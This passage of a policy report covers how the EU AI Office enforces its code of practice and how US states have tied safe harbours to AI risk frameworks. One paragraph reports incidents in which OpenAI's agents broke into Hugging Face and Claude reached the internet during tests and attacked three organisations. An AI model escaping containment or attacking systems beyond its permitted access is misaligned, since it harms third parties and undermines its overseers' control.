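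At least ten of those 30 companies cannot have signed the copyright chapter, since it has only 21 signatories. The Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions, but it has not named them. If it did, researchers could compare how often signatories and non-signatories comply with a duty that binds both, though the companies that signed may have been more willing to publish in the first place.

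The first serious cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. At the end of July, OpenAI set out how its practices aligned with the code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman told the providers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports.

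By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies.

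The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened while the companies were testing models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the law applies to such research. If they are right, the code's signatories could have promised more than the Commission can enforce, because they committed to managing risks throughout a model's development.

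The AI Office also has few people for the task. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' frameworks, argues that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. A common code helps a small office because it can check 21 companies against one text, while each company that refuses to sign adds work.

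### Waiting for technical standards

The Act still lacks detailed text for high-risk systems like the code's text for models. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define it for a system that reads X-rays or one that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies are supposed to fill such gaps with technical standards. Following them will be voluntary, but authorities will presume that a company that does so complies with the Act. Without such standards, a company has to work out for itself what the duty means, and the authorities may disagree.

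In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by the spring of 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties and gave the missing standards as a main reason. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

The resulting amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. From 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.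 A ban needs no technical standard, so legislators could add one quickly while postponing the duties on oversight and accuracy.

The voluntary texts came into legal effect at very different speeds. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and it was part of a law in force nine months later. The code of practice went from publication to enforcement in just over a year. The expert group published its requirement for human oversight in April 2019, and the first companies will have to meet the matching article more than eight and a half years later. The OECD's wording could go into the Act almost unchanged, and the code filled in duties that legislators had already agreed. The guidelines took longer because they needed a statute and then standards specific enough for companies to test their products against.

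National authorities could cause further delays, because they will enforce most of the high-risk rules. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The deadline was August 2025.

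## Risk management standards as a legal defence in US states

The EU is still waiting for technical standards that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act, but some US states have relied on existing standards. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws with safe harbours, which protect companies in some circumstances if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, each company writes its own framework. Colorado repealed its safe harbour before it took effect. The longest experience with such provisions comes from a 2018 Ohio law on cybersecurity.

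### The two main standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is free and voluntary, and it has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for AI systems), map (set out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test the system) and manage (decide what to do about the risks). NIST lists 72 outcomes under these functions, but each organisation decides which ones matter to it and how much risk to accept.

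The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard like ISO 14001, in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation has to write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and keep improving. An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking the quality of data, and the organisation may omit a control if it records why. It can then pay an outside auditor for a certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks. NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

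| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Guidance | Requirements for a management system |
| Who checks | The organisation itself | The organisation, plus an outside auditor if it wants a certificate |
| What it may leave out | Outcomes it considers irrelevant | Controls, with written reasons |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The organisation | The organisation |
| Evidence | Its own records | Its own records, audit reports and a certificate |

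NIST also publishes tables called crosswalks, which match the outcomes in its framework with related parts of other standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for a written record of who is responsible for managing AI risk, so one document can serve for both. The two standards agree on actions much more than the ethics principles of 2016 to 2023 did. But a crosswalk shows only that two passages cover the same subject, so an organisation that meets one may not meet the other.

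Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, considers the NIST framework flexible but short on guidance about specific laws, and ISO/IEC 42001 easy to audit but generic. He recommends a third framework, which adapts NIST's to Canadian law and grew from 31 controls to 57 in about a year. His company promotes it, so he has an interest in finding the other two incomplete.

### What Colorado offered in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as age or race.

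The standards mattered in two provisions of the Colorado AI Act. The first required a company that used a high-risk system to have a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, as well as the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. If the company also carried out its other duties, such as yearly impact assessments and consumer notices, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that companies could demonstrate reasonable care with a programme consistent with NIST's framework, but it omits those other duties.

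The second provision gave a defence to companies that had broken the law. A company could escape liability if it "discovers and cures" the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and was "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The provision joined the two standards with "and", so a company relying on them had to comply with both. This may have been a drafting error, since the rule on risk programmes used "or".

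Instead of the NIST or ISO standards, a company could use another nationally or internationally recognised framework whose standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's requirements. Etemad's framework, for example, would have had to count as recognised and match Colorado's requirements on discrimination.

The attorney general had most of the power to decide whether a company qualified for the defence. He could designate further frameworks at his discretion and write rules on how he would recognise them. A company using the defence had to demonstrate to him that it qualified, even though only he could bring a case. If they disagreed, a court would presumably have had to decide.

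Colorado also borrowed definitions. It defined red teaming as NIST does, and its definition of an AI system closely followed the OECD's 2023 wording, as the EU's did. Legislators referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so a revision by NIST would have changed what Colorado expected without a vote in the state legislature. This was a practical concern because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

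### A lender chooses

Suppose Colorado's 2024 Act had taken effect and a lender with 200 employees used a purchased AI model to screen applicants in the state. The example uses a non-bank lender because the Act treated banks as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on AI. The model approves 70 per cent of applicants under 60 and 55 per cent of older ones.

If the lender follows NIST's framework, it names a manager responsible for the model and lists the groups the model might treat unfairly. It then compares approval rates, finds the 15-percentage-point gap, and investigates. It might learn that the model penalises people who have left work, and decide to remove that factor. The evidence is a file of the lender's own policies, test results and decisions, which nobody outside the company has checked.

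Under ISO/IEC 42001, the lender does much of the same work but also has to define which activities its management system covers, justify the controls it omits, audit itself and have its senior managers review the results. An outside auditor then samples the records and interviews staff. If the lender passes, it can show the attorney general a certificate and audit reports.

The Act accepted either standard for the risk programme, so the lender could choose the easier one. Suppose that, without a defence, the lender faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 million penalty, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A NIST programme costs $8,000 a year and the attorney general would accept it as a defence half the time, so it saves $10,000 a year on average and leaves the lender $2,000 better off. A certificate costs $40,000 a year and he would accept it nine times in ten, so it saves $18,000 and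 leaves the lender $22,000 worse off. At these costs and acceptance rates, the lender would prefer the certificate to the NIST programme only if its expected penalties were above $80,000 a year.

The lender can also make either standard easier to meet through its own choices. Under NIST's framework, it could decide that a 15-point gap is within its tolerance. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could certify its customer service chatbot and leave out the lending model. An attorney general would probably notice the omission because the certificate states its scope. The tolerance is harder to challenge because neither standard says how large a gap is acceptable.

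The gap would still have mattered to the lender, because the presumption and the defence applied only in cases the attorney general brought under the Act. A rejected applicant could sue under ordinary discrimination law, where neither would help the lender.

### Repeal before the Act took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to agree in the 2025 session. In August 2025 a special session postponed the Act's effective date to 30 June 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports.

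A working group that Governor Polis formed in October 2025 proposed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act the following March, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, xAI had asked a federal court to block the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to this lawsuit, industry opposition and complaints that the Act was too complex. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

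The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any other risk management framework. Legislators dropped the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, risk programmes, impact assessments and legal defence. They replaced its OECD-based definition of AI with one of "automated decision-making technology", which covers only technology that processes personal data. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people when such technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role and must offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

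Under the new law, the lender gets no legal benefit from having followed either standard. Compliance depends on whether rejected applicants receive a proper notice and whether a trained person with the power to reverse a rejection reviews it. The lender may combine this notice with the one that federal credit law already requires.

Companies still have a chance to correct violations. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give them 60 days to do so before suing, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The 2024 defence applied only if a company found the violation itself. Now a company can wait until the attorney general finds it, so it has less reason to test its own systems.

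As of December 2026, Colorado has no safe harbour for following an AI framework, and none ever took effect. The Act that replaced the original may not be enforceable immediately. The attorney general agreed not to enforce either Act until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and this suspension was still in place in early October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). He also says he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, considers this too vague to plan around and wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

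### Texas and Ohio

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, still refers to NIST. Its defence resembles Colorado's but relies less on the framework. A company is protected if it discovers its own violation, for example through feedback or adversarial testing. If it relies on an internal review, it must also "substantially" comply with NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, a supplement to the main framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. Unlike Colorado, Texas sets no equivalence test for the other framework.

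The Texas defence would do little for the lender. NIST wrote the profile for systems that produce text or images, so ISO/IEC 42001 would be a better fit for a model that scores loan applications. More importantly, Texas prohibits building or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes is not enough to prove intent, so a lender that did not intend to discriminate against older applicants would rarely need the defence.

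Since November 2018, Ohio's Data Protection Act has given companies a defence against negligence suits over data breaches if their written security programme "reasonably conforms" to one of the listed frameworks. These include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two of NIST's more detailed catalogues of security measures, the ISO/IEC 27000 series, and the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. Companies subject to certain federal rules, such as those on medical or financial data, can follow those rules instead. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

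| | Colorado, 2024 Act | Texas, 2025 act | Ohio, 2018 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named standards | NIST AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST generative AI profile | Several security frameworks |
| Others allowed | If recognised and equivalent to the Act's requirements | If recognised | No, apart from listed federal rules and the card industry's standard |
| Must the company find the problem itself? | Yes, for the defence | Yes, or show another ground | No |
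| Protects against | The attorney general | The attorney general | Negligence claims after a breach |
| Status in December 2026 | Repealed, never in force | In force | In force |

Ohio's legislators listed the frameworks that count. This avoids Colorado's argument over equivalence but excludes any good framework not on the list. Companies can choose among the listed frameworks, so a small shop can use the Center for Internet Security's short set of controls while a defence contractor uses NIST's much longer catalogue.

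No study appears to have measured whether the Ohio law changed how companies protect data. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, and Iowa did so in 2023, but this is evidence of support among legislators, not of the laws' effects. Because the laws passed at different times, researchers could compare data breaches across states, much as Heilmayr and Lambin compared forest clearing in Chile. They would need to know where each breached company was based and whether it had a programme, and companies rarely publish whether they have one. Breach counts also depend on how many attacks companies detect. The menu of standards in Ohio's law has survived for eight years, but without such a study its effect on safety remains unknown.

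### Useful choice or paperwork

The case for these laws is that they make the overlap between frameworks useful. A statute that lists acceptable frameworks gives a clear set of options to the confused companies that Faveri and colleagues describe. A company can pick the framework that suits its size or that its customers already ask for, and do the work once. Colorado would also have accepted an impact assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar to the one Colorado required. A statute that refers to the latest version of a framework gains some of the flexibility that Marchant values in soft law.

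Critics can reply that such a law rewards paperwork. Both AI standards describe how to manage risk without limiting how much harm a system may do, so a company can follow either one carefully and still run a discriminatory model. In the chemical industry, outside certification of a similar kind of standard had no discernible effect on emissions, which supports the objection. Lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe Colorado's change as a shift from "papering defenses" to carrying out clear rules, but they advise businesses, which also face lighter requirements under the new rules.

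The objection is strongest against Ohio's law and against Colorado's presumption of reasonable care, which did not depend on whether a company had found or fixed anything. It is weaker against the defence in Colorado's 2024 Act, which would have failed unless the company had discovered and corrected the violation, however complete its records. That condition gave companies a reason to look for discrimination, but also a reason to describe a problem as fixed when they had only reduced it.

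Colorado's repeal suggests that businesses did not value the safe harbour very highly, because they pressed for an end to the duty of care even though this would also end the defence. Many had probably already set up risk programmes for the June 2026 deadline, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out, and now have to decide whether to keep them. If researchers could find out how many do, they would learn how much of this work companies consider worth doing when no law rewards it.
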